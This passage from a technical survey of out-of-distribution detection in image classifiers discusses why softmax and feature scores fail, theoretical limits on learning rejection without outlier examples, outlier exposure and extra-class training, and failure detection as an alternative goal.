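Narasimhan and colleagues prove more generally that for any MSP threshold, they can construct a problem on which it is wrong about every input. When all K known classes are equally probable for an input, its MSP is 1/K, however probable the new class is. For example, if there are two known classes and foxes are the new class, a photograph with a 4% chance of showing a fox and one with a 90% chance can both have an MSP of 0.5. If the threshold accepts photographs with this MSP, the problem can be constructed so that nearly all of them show foxes, and if it rejects them, so that almost none do.

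In the proof, the choice of problem depends on the threshold. Photographs A and B give a slightly different result, because they form a single problem on which every threshold makes a mistake. Neither argument shows how often this happens with real photographs.

Narasimhan and colleagues also rewrite the best rule in terms of MSP. If the system should reject when the probability of a new class exceeds t, the rule becomes:

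reject x if MSP > (highest true probability of any known class) / (1 − t)

With t = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.48/0.5 = 0.96 for A and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for B, so the rule correctly accepts A and rejects B. It rejects inputs whose MSP is above the cut-off, the opposite of the usual rule. But developers can't simply reverse their detectors, because the cut-off differs between inputs and depends on true probabilities that the classifier doesn't know.

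The same failure can occur far from the training data. Suppose one number, x, describes each photograph, with cats following a bell curve centred on −2 and dogs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the probability of dog is 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). It is 50% at x = 0 and practically 100% at x = 10, where there are almost no dogs. An MSP threshold that rejects 5% of cats and dogs rejects only inputs between about −0.43 and 0.43, so it accepts an input at x = 10. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) makes the general point that softmax confidence can flag an OOD input only if it falls closer to a decision boundary than nearly all the training data. A density score can flag an OOD input anywhere outside the training clusters.

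Other scores based on the known classes can fail too. Narasimhan and colleagues simulated four bell-shaped classes and left one out of training. The missing class tended to get a higher MSP and a higher maximum logit than the known classes.

### Uncertain known images and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues looked for real versions of A and B. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. A classifier should divide its probability between the labels for such a photograph, even though it is in-distribution. The researchers used human annotations to pick out these images and found that five networks were much more uncertain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. When these images were the ID set and ImageNet-OOD supplied the new classes, AUROC was only about 60%.

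The opposite error is easy to produce with a small network. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly like its confidence on real trucks. Logit-based scores also failed with networks trained on ImageNet, where every such score performed close to chance on pictures of stripes from a texture collection.

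Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three OOD sets. It averaged 66.5% for MSP and more than 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy, so all four scores missed most OOD images on average. These rates are poor for a deployed detector, but they don't show why the scores missed those images. The results on multi-label images and trucks are more direct evidence about label uncertainty.

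Their language test is weaker evidence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither had an FPR95 of about 95% on SNLI, a dataset with the same three labels but with sentences from image captions. Under the label-disjoint definition, the system should accept those inputs, so accepting about 95% of them is close to the right behaviour.

### When a dog has the features of a cat

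Scores computed from features don't depend on the classifier's uncertainty between labels, but they depend on what the network learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then used dogs as the new class. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

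As with the dog-versus-vehicle classifier, features shared by most furry animals are enough for the training task. Adding a logit score to a feature score doesn't help when the features overlap, because the last layer computes the logits from those features. When Li and colleagues added MSP to the Mahalanobis distance, the sum helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

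A weak result can have two causes. The features may lack the information that separates known classes from new ones, or they may contain it while the score fails to use it. Li and colleagues designed an oracle test to distinguish the two:

1. Compute the features of ID and OOD images with an ordinary trained network.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using labelled examples of both.
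3. Measure its AUROC on held-out features. The gap between this AUROC and 100% estimates the error caused by features that can't be separated.
4. Find the main directions in which the ID and OOD features vary, and recompute the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever works best. Any improvement estimates the error caused by irrelevant features.

No real detector could use this procedure, because it requires examples of the OOD images. On hard test sets even the oracle couldn't fully separate the groups, so some information seemed to be missing. But choosing the best directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

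The best directions depended on the OOD set. With one small transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who knows only the ID data can't tell which directions to keep.

Li and colleagues call the error left by the oracle "irreducible", which is too strong. The oracle is linear, and a more flexible detector might separate features that a linear boundary cannot. The oracle also uses only the network's final features, not the photograph itself.

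In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. A linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. When the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the ID-only detectors reached 51% to 60% and the supervised classifier 88%. The information needed to separate the new class was present, but the ID data did not show where to find it. The comparison favours the supervised classifier, though, because it was trained on examples of the new class.

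Some of the unused information may be recoverable without OOD examples. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that training suppresses evidence of a new class by giving small weights to features that don't help distinguish the known classes. Their score uses the features both before and after the last layer's weights are applied, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods on several architectures. It could help detect a fox when the network computes the relevant features but barely uses them, but not when it never computes them.

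### Why more data can make models agree about an aeroplane

Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from ambiguous photographs. It is high when the models in an ensemble make different predictions, as they may for a photograph of an aeroplane.

But the models disagree about the probabilities of known labels, and more photographs of cats and dogs can settle that disagreement. Suppose one feature measures how much shiny metal a photograph shows. Metal doesn't help to tell cats from dogs, so its correct weight in the classifier is zero. With few training photographs, plausible models give it different weights, some favouring cat and others dog. An aeroplane shows a lot of metal, which magnifies these differences. As the training set grows, the spread of plausible weights shrinks roughly with the square root of its size:

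| Training photographs | Standard deviation of the aeroplane's log-odds (dog against cat) | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The table assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve centred on zero. With a million photographs, all the plausible models give metal no weight and make the same prediction for the aeroplane, even though it belongs to neither class.

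Li and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added ID data, the range of plausible models narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary model. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is different from being OOD, since unlimited ID data would remove the uncertainty but new classes would still exist.

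That conclusion is right about what mutual information means, but lower values don't necessarily make it a worse detector. If mutual information fell by the same factor for every input, AUROC would stay the same. The effect on detection depends on whether it falls faster for new classes than for known ones.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that lower disagreement came with worse detection in one test and slightly better detection in another. Kirsch sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured disagreement between the groups. Larger groups disagreed less because averaging hid the disagreement within each group and brought the groups' predictions closer together. As the groups grew, AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly fell. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks also had lower mutual information,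 but AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over its own parts much as an ensemble does, although other explanations are possible.

### The best method depends on the task

Researchers often use OOD detection to judge how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty. If detecting OOD inputs and estimating epistemic uncertainty are different problems, a method could be good at one and bad at the other. Paplhám and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by comparing 14 methods, including ensembles and dropout, on several tasks.

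One task was to identify inputs with high regret, where the classifier's prediction is much worse than the best possible prediction. Suppose 60% of people label a blurry photograph "cat" and 40% label it "dog". A classifier that gives the same probabilities has no regret, even though it is very uncertain, while one that gives "cat" 95% has high regret. Mutual information is an estimate of regret, but measuring the true value requires knowing how people's answers are distributed. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

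They ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10H | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Regret, with two different random seeds | 0.93 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 |
| Active learning and near-OOD detection | 0.34 |
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
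| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |

In active learning, the system uses its uncertainty to choose which inputs people should label next. The correlation between seeds is high, so the low correlations aren't just noise from training. But a correlation of 0.18 from only 14 methods is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 0.6. Results on other datasets vary. Across a group of specialised image collections, the median correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.21. For estimating age from photographs of faces, it was 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD images.

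The disagreement makes sense because the tasks have different ideal scores. The likelihood ratio, which is best for OOD detection, doesn't depend on the classifier's predictions, while regret depends on how wrong they are. For a fox, no split of probability between cat and dog is correct, so there is no right answer to compare the classifier's prediction with.

Hofman and colleagues tested a measure of epistemic uncertainty that is zero when all the models choose the same label. It was the best measure for active learning but did worse than mutual information, another measure of epistemic uncertainty, at OOD detection. Someone choosing an uncertainty method for a reject option should therefore test it on OOD detection rather than rely on its results on other tasks.

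### How well an imperfect score can work

A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, as long as new classes score higher than known ones often enough. Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 80% of photographs of new classes and 20% of photographs of known classes, and confident about the rest. The AUROC is then 80%, about what MSP achieved on ImageNet-OOD. This is much better than guessing, even though a fifth of the new-class photographs resemble B and a fifth of the known ones resemble A.

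The same detector would do badly at a strict threshold. To accept 95% of known photographs, it would have to accept all those with confident predictions and three quarters of those with uncertain ones. It would then miss 80% of the images from new classes. So the same detector can support both the reply that these scores often work and the complaint that they miss most OOD images.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the scores often work because deep networks detect new classes through the absence of familiar features. A photograph of something unrelated to the training classes activates few of the features the network learned, so its logits tend to be low. This would also explain the failure on dogs, which share many features with cats. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls such cases the "familiarity trap", in which a network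 confidently classifies a new class as a similar known one.

Larger models trained on more varied images should learn more features, which leaves fewer new classes without any distinguishing ones. Li and colleagues' miss rates support this. DINOv2 ViT-G/14 is a very large version of DINOv2, trained on internet images:

| OOD set and score | FPR95, ResNet-50 | FPR95, DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
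| ImageNet-OOD, MSP | 77% | 56% |
| ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | 80% | 45% |
| Textures, MSP | 66% | 48% |
| Textures, maximum logit | 54% | 34% |

Even with the larger model, the oracle test on ImageNet-OOD had more than 5% error because it couldn't separate some of the features. The best of six ordinary scores did much worse than the oracle.

Newer results are more encouraging. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a simple Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2. The method used no class labels, so it did not rely on label uncertainty. Its AUROC was 86.5% on SSB-hard and 90.8% on NINCO, two difficult sets of new classes, and a more complex detector did little or no better. But a detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high miss rate, and even the larger DINOv3-7B missed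 most new classes in the earlier test on mislabelled ImageNet photographs.

Pretraining may also help because the model has already seen the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that MSP's AUROC generally rose with classification accuracy. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC, although their accuracy was hardly different. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on the classes they were supposed to detect. Those classes were still OOD by the label-disjoint definition, and the improvement is useful to anyone whose OOD inputs resemble the pretraining data. But it is weaker evidence that pretraining helps detect objects the pretraining data didn't include.

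Broad features can also lack the detail that a specialised task needs, but a classifier trained on only one kind of image can lose broader information. If every training image is a medical scan, knowing that an image is a scan doesn't help to predict its label. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that a network which keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels will discard this fact. Real networks keep some unneeded information, but classifiers trained on medical images still had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits.

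Pretrained features without further training had the opposite problem. FPR95 was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for new classes within the same domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore first use a filter based on the pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then use a detector based on the specialised classifier to look for new classes among the rest. In a hospital, the filter would catch a photograph of a cat uploaded by mistake, but detecting an unfamiliar disease would still depend on whether the specialised classifier had learned features that reveal it.

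## Whether rejection can be learned without examples of what to reject

Developers of a disease classifier can collect scans of known diseases, but not of a disease that nobody has described yet. Scores from ordinary classifiers often fail to distinguish such new classes from known ones. A better training method might still learn what to reject from the known classes alone. Whether such a method can exist is a question for learning theory, which studies what a finite training sample can guarantee.

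In ordinary classification, if the rules a method can choose from are not too varied, a rule that does well on enough training data will do almost as well on new data. This holds for any distribution, provided the training and new data both come from it. An OOD detector has no such guarantee, because its training sample contains no information about the new classes or about their share π of future inputs.

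### What a learner would have to achieve

Fang and colleagues measure a learner against the best rule available to it. Let H be the family of rules it can choose from, and let R_D(h) be the risk of rule h, meaning its average loss on the mixture D of ID and OOD inputs. If every mistake costs 1, the risk is the error rate. OOD detection is learnable under risk if some algorithm A satisfies

E_S[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n) for every D under consideration

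Here S is a sample of n labelled ID examples, inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest risk that rules in H can approach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm only has to approach this lowest risk, even if it isn't zero, but the same algorithm and the same ε(n) must work for every D.

The definition for AUROC has the same form. The algorithm chooses a score from a family, and the gap between that score's AUROC and the best AUROC in the family must shrink to zero.

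### When known and new classes overlap

Some photographs could come from either a known class or a new one, as with violins and violas. The earlier example with two bell curves has this kind of overlap, with ID inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1). Even a learner that knew both curves would not know π, and the best cut-off depends on it:

| Rule | Error rate if 1% of inputs are OOD | Error rate if 50% are OOD |
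| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject x above 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Reject x above 3.30 | 1.0% | 45.2% |

Each rule is optimal for one of the two shares and far from optimal for the other. The training data come from N(0, 1) in both cases, so more of them wouldn't help the learner choose between the rules.

Fang and colleagues generalize this into a test. If the two distributions are fixed and only π is unknown, detection is learnable under risk exactly when the lowest risk on every mixture equals the weighted average of the lowest risks on ID and OOD inputs taken separately. With a single known class, both of those separate risks are zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs and rejecting everything makes none on OOD inputs. Detection is therefore learnable under risk only if a single rule makes no errors on the mixture, which is impossible when the two distributions overlap.

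AUROC doesn't depend on π, but it does depend on where the OOD inputs are. Suppose they come from either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1), and the learner doesn't know which. The best score is x in the first case and −x in the second, each with an AUROC of 92.1%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner has to use one score for both.

A score's average AUROC over the two cases equals its AUROC when half the OOD inputs come from each curve. For that mixture, the likelihood ratio rises with distance from zero, so |x| is the best score, and its AUROC of 85.5% is the highest average any score can reach. Therefore, however much ID data an algorithm has, its AUROC is at least 6.6 percentage points below the best possible in at least one of the two cases.

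Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable under AUROC if the OOD inputs can have any distribution and the family of scores contains two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Every family of practical interest contains two such scores.

### When they do not overlap

Clear photographs of dogs and aeroplanes don't overlap, so some rule separates them perfectly, but the learner may be unable to find it. In ordinary two-class problems, learning is possible if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can accept and reject in every possible combination. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is not enough for OOD detection if, for every input, the family contains a rule that rejects it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

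Known and new classes could be interleaved in any pattern, and a limited family of boundaries can't fit every pattern. When no rule in the family fits, the learner has to wrongly reject some ID inputs or accept some OOD inputs, and the better choice again depends on π.

Rejection can be learned without examples of what to reject if there are finitely many possible inputs and the learner can choose from a family that contains almost every rule. With enough data, it can memorise nearly all the inputs that known classes produce and reject the rest. For the neural networks that Fang and colleagues study, detection is learnable when known and unknown classes don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a system that memorised its training photographs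 would reject almost every new photograph of a dog.

More useful conditions restrict what the OOD inputs can be. If only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable under risk exactly when each of them meets one condition. For any margin, however small, a single rule must come within that margin of the lowest ID risk and of the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution that might accompany the ID distribution. The bell curves at 2 and −2 fail this condition because no single rule suits both. Another condition requires ID and OOD inputs together to cover the whole input space fairly evenly, so any sizeable region with no training examples must belong to the new classes. Detection is then also learnable if the family of rules is suitable and contains a perfect one.

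### Letting the amount of data vary

The definition of learnability is also strict because one bound ε(n) has to cover every problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Developers could then know in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach the required accuracy and stop, but the number of examples can depend on the problem, with no common limit.

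Suppose every OOD input is more than a known distance d from every input that the known classes can produce. Then the learner can accept anything within d of a training example and reject everything else. This rule never accepts an OOD input, so its only errors are false rejections. The learner can keep collecting ID examples until the rule accepts nearly all of a fresh batch of them.

The number of examples that takes depends on how spread out the known classes are. Ten tight clusters might need a few dozen examples, and a million clusters would need millions. Some finite sample size is enough for each problem, so detection is non-uniformly learnable. But the number of clusters has no limit, so no single sample size is enough for every problem, and detection is not uniformly learnable.

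Garov and Chaudhuri compare several assumptions. The second to fifth rows of the table also assume no overlap:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap, nothing else | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| The ID or OOD density changes smoothly, at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
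| The ID region is convex, with no holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Non-uniform learnability reverses the negative result in three rows. Smoothness helps for much the same reason as distance. If the OOD density is zero at every ID input and can't rise quickly, few OOD inputs can be very close to an ID input.

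The first row stays negative because the ID data could have a gap too narrow for the sample to reveal. Suppose the ID inputs look evenly spread between 0 and 1. They might cover the whole interval, or they might leave out a stretch one-billionth as wide, with every OOD input at a single point inside it. A million draws from the whole interval have only about a 0.1% chance of landing in that stretch, so the sample can almost never distinguish the two cases. A learner that accepts the whole interval misses every OOD input if the gap exists. A learner that guards against a gap anywhere has to reject much of the interval, so it wrongly rejects many ID inputs if there is no gap.

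Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an error rate of at least π(1 − π) on some problem of this kind, where π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. When 10% of inputs are OOD, that minimum is 9%, barely better than the 10% from accepting everything. Their argument also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because a family of rules with a VC dimension of only 1 contains a perfect rule for these problems.

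These are worst-case results, in which an opponent can put the new class where the learner is weakest. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data are easier than the worst case and benchmarks test something closer to an average case. That is plausible, but helpful assumptions about the data are hard to check. A minimum distance between classes might hold for some features but not for others, such as those that failed to separate dogs from cats in the earlier experiment.

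The sample sizes in the proofs are also enormous. For the minimum-distance rule, the bound on sample size grows with the number of small cubes needed to cover the ID region. If that region is ten times as wide as the minimum distance, the proof allows for up to 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. Neural network feature spaces often have hundreds of dimensions.

### Training on sample outliers

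Since some assumption about OOD inputs is unavoidable, developers can supply one through examples. They collect images from other classes, called outliers, and hope that what the network learns from them carries over to new classes. The best-known method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be undecided about the outliers. For a classifier with K labels, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses this loss:

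L = E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_outliers[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)]

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second, weighted by λ, is smallest when all K labels get the same probability. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an outlier 95% cat and 5% dog, the second term is 1.52 before weighting. At 50% each, it falls to its minimum, log 2 ≈ 0.69. After training, the system uses MSP as before.

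For classifiers trained on CIFAR images, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, without the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The outliers and the test sets were separate. Average AUROCs for MSP rose on every task, including these:

| Training classes | MSP alone | MSP after outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
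| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 newsgroup subjects | 82.7% | 97.7% |

Some of this learning carried over to very different images. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters. Images distorted with noise didn't work as training outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

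Li and colleagues found a similar benefit on most new-class tests when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from other ImageNet classes. Detection of handwritten digits did not improve, probably because digits look very different from the natural photographs in the outlier set.

Outliers also influence detectors that never train on them, because developers often use a sample of OOD data to choose a detector's settings. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that this sample may not represent the OOD inputs the detector will actually face. They propose a tuning method that uses only the classifier's training data. It consistently beat simpler alternatives for detectors with many settings and roughly matched them for detectors with few.

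### A class for "none of these"

Outlier exposure still rejects an input when the network is uncertain which known label applies. The alternative is to add an extra output, label K + 1, and train the network to assign outliers to it. The uncertainty score is then the probability of the extra label. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, train such a network with the ordinary classification loss, so there is no λ to choose.

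Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what each method would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. The extra label's probability becomes P(OOD | x), with the training outliers standing in for the OOD distribution. Like the likelihood ratio, it is the best possible score if future OOD inputs have the same distribution as the outliers. Outlier exposure instead leads to

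p_k(x) = P(ID | x) P(k | x, ID) + P(OOD | x) / K

This mixes the probability of being OOD with doubt about the known labels. The earlier photographs A (either a cat or a dog) and B (probably a fox) show the effect, assuming that the training outliers are foxes, in the same proportion as in future inputs:

| Photograph | Probability of fox | 1 − MSP, ordinary training | 1 − MSP, outlier exposure | Probability of extra label |
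| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 90% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Even with ideal outliers, outlier exposure wrongly ranks A as slightly more likely to be OOD than B. Adding the extra label corrects the order.

In practice the difference is smaller. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported large gains over outlier exposure with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, such as an AUROC of 94% against 87% on photographs of places, though their method did worse on house numbers and random noise. But they mostly compared their results with published ones, so the training also differed. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods in the same way, they all performed similarly. *POEM* (2022), which introduced a method for selecting useful outliers, also reported only a small difference on CIFAR-100, where replacing the extra label with an energy-based loss lowered the method's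 average FPR95 by about 2 percentage points.

The choice of outliers may matter more than the choice of loss. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for outliers, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers closely resemble the OOD inputs the network later receives.

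Two kinds of outlier are a very narrow sample, so this experiment is weak evidence about Thulasidasan and colleagues' network, which was trained on 100,000 varied images. But a varied collection can be hard to fit into one class. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) therefore uses a separate extra label for each group of training outliers and adds up their probabilities to get the uncertainty score. The individual labels don't matter in deployment, since none of those groups appears among the new conditions in the test.

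### The cost in accuracy

Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images can also lower its confidence on unusual images of known classes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure, which trains a network this way, reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10% and also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) calls this conflict a dilemma between detection and generalization. It proves a lower bound on the classification loss for covariate-shifted images, and the bound rises as predictions on new classes become more even. The bound also depends on how differently the available models can behave on the two kinds of image. If a network processes noisy images of dogs much as it processes images of foxes, training it to give even predictions on foxes will also affect its predictions on the noisy dogs. The bound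 becomes too low to matter when the network can treat the two very differently, so the proof doesn't show that every detector must classify covariate-shifted images worse.

The experiments show a large cost on CIFAR-10. The outliers were small ImageNet images, and the covariate-shifted images were CIFAR-10 test images with added noise:

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
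| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy loss on outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure barely changed accuracy on ordinary images but lowered it by 15 percentage points on noisy ones, so a developer who tested only ordinary images would miss the drop. The original work on outlier exposure used a λ chosen to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

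A smaller weight λ reduces the damage. In a separate comparison, a weight of 0.0005 cut FPR95 from 35% to 8%, while the error rate on noisy images rose from 10% to 14%. Making the weight 1,000 times larger lowered FPR95 only to 6% but raised the error rate to 19%. With the energy loss, the smallest weight improved detection without lowering accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.1 points, but it also improved detection much less.

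The proposed remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning, separates doubt about the label from doubt about whether the input is familiar. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. For cat and dog, Dirichlet parameters of (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give an average prediction of 90% cat. But the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with (90, 10) and 9 with (9, 1), so the second distribution represents more doubt without changing the prediction.

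Developers fine-tune a trained classifier on ID images and outliers. The loss rewards correct labels on ID images and a wider spread of predictions on outliers, and penalises any change in the average prediction on outliers. The detector uses the spread as its uncertainty score. An image of a fox can therefore get a high uncertainty score even if the classifier still predicts 90% cat, and the classifier is more likely to keep labelling a noisy image of a dog correctly.

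On CIFAR-100, this method had an FPR95 of 12%, compared with 22% for outlier exposure. It kept accuracy on noisy images at 56%, the same as ordinary training, while outlier exposure reduced it to 45%. Adding the penalty on changed predictions to the energy loss also restored accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, to 87%, with an FPR95 of 6%. Adding it to outlier exposure restored accuracy but raised FPR95 to 30%, which may be because outlier exposure works by changing the predictions that the penalty is meant to preserve.

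Decoupled uncertainty learning still needs example outliers, so its performance depends on how well they represent future inputs. The accuracy figures also count labels that the detector would withhold, so users might see fewer correct answers than reported.

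## Rejecting new classes versus rejecting mistakes

Suppose a classifier's classes include cats and dogs but not foxes, and it labels a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a fox as "cat". Both labels are equally wrong for the user, but a perfect OOD detector would reject only the fox, because dogs are a known class. In failure detection, the system should instead reject every input that the classifier would label wrongly and accept the rest.

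| Photograph and predicted label | Reject new classes | Reject any shift | Reject mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on grass, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Dog on grass, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Fox on grass, any label | Reject | Reject | Reject |

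All three definitions reject the fox, but only failure detection depends on the predicted label. Averly and Chao point out that the other two are special cases of failure detection. If a classifier labelled every known class correctly in every style, rejecting its mistakes would mean rejecting only new classes. If it were always right on ordinary photographs and always wrong on sketches, rejecting its mistakes would mean rejecting any shift.

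Real classifiers get some covariate-shifted images right and others wrong. In Averly and Chao's tests, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 36% of ImageNet renditions correctly, and a large CLIP model 88%. Accepting every rendition would be a bad policy for the ResNet-50 but a fairly good one for the CLIP model. The right decision for a particular sketch can therefore change when developers replace the model.

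### The case for rejecting mistakes

Researchers often justify OOD detection as a way to stop classifiers from failing silently. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that the usual tests don't measure this, because they check whether a detector identifies outliers, regardless of whether the classifier gets them wrong.

Failure detection also removes the need to decide how unusual an image must be to count as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. No step is an obvious threshold for OOD, but the classifier's answer for each photograph can be checked against its label. Guérin and colleagues call an input that the model gets wrong "out of model scope". *Unifying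 Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction between OOD and out-of-model-scope inputs for vision systems that help aircraft land.

Guérin and colleagues then used the true ID and OOD labels of the test images to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure how many of the classifier's mistakes it would catch. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of them. The rest were mistakes on known classes.

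That figure depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 photographs, of which 1% are OOD, and its classifier is right on 95% of the others. The classifier makes 100 errors on new classes and 495 on known ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on many kinds of shift. Their measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. These are two of their scores for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

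| Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| With new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| With house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The values in the last three rows are high for any score because the average includes thresholds that accept every new-class image. The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes but worse on mistakes on known classes. Across all the datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures.

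Some earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP. Transformers' top probabilities are often so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which creates tied scores. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 86% to 95% just by switching to 64-bit numbers.

### The case for a separate new-class detector

A system that rejects all mistakes groups foxes with misclassified dogs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that detecting new classes remains useful for collecting data and for systems that keep learning after deployment. Developers may want to add a "fox" label if many rejected photographs show foxes, whereas photographs of dogs would mean the classifier needs better training on a label it already has.

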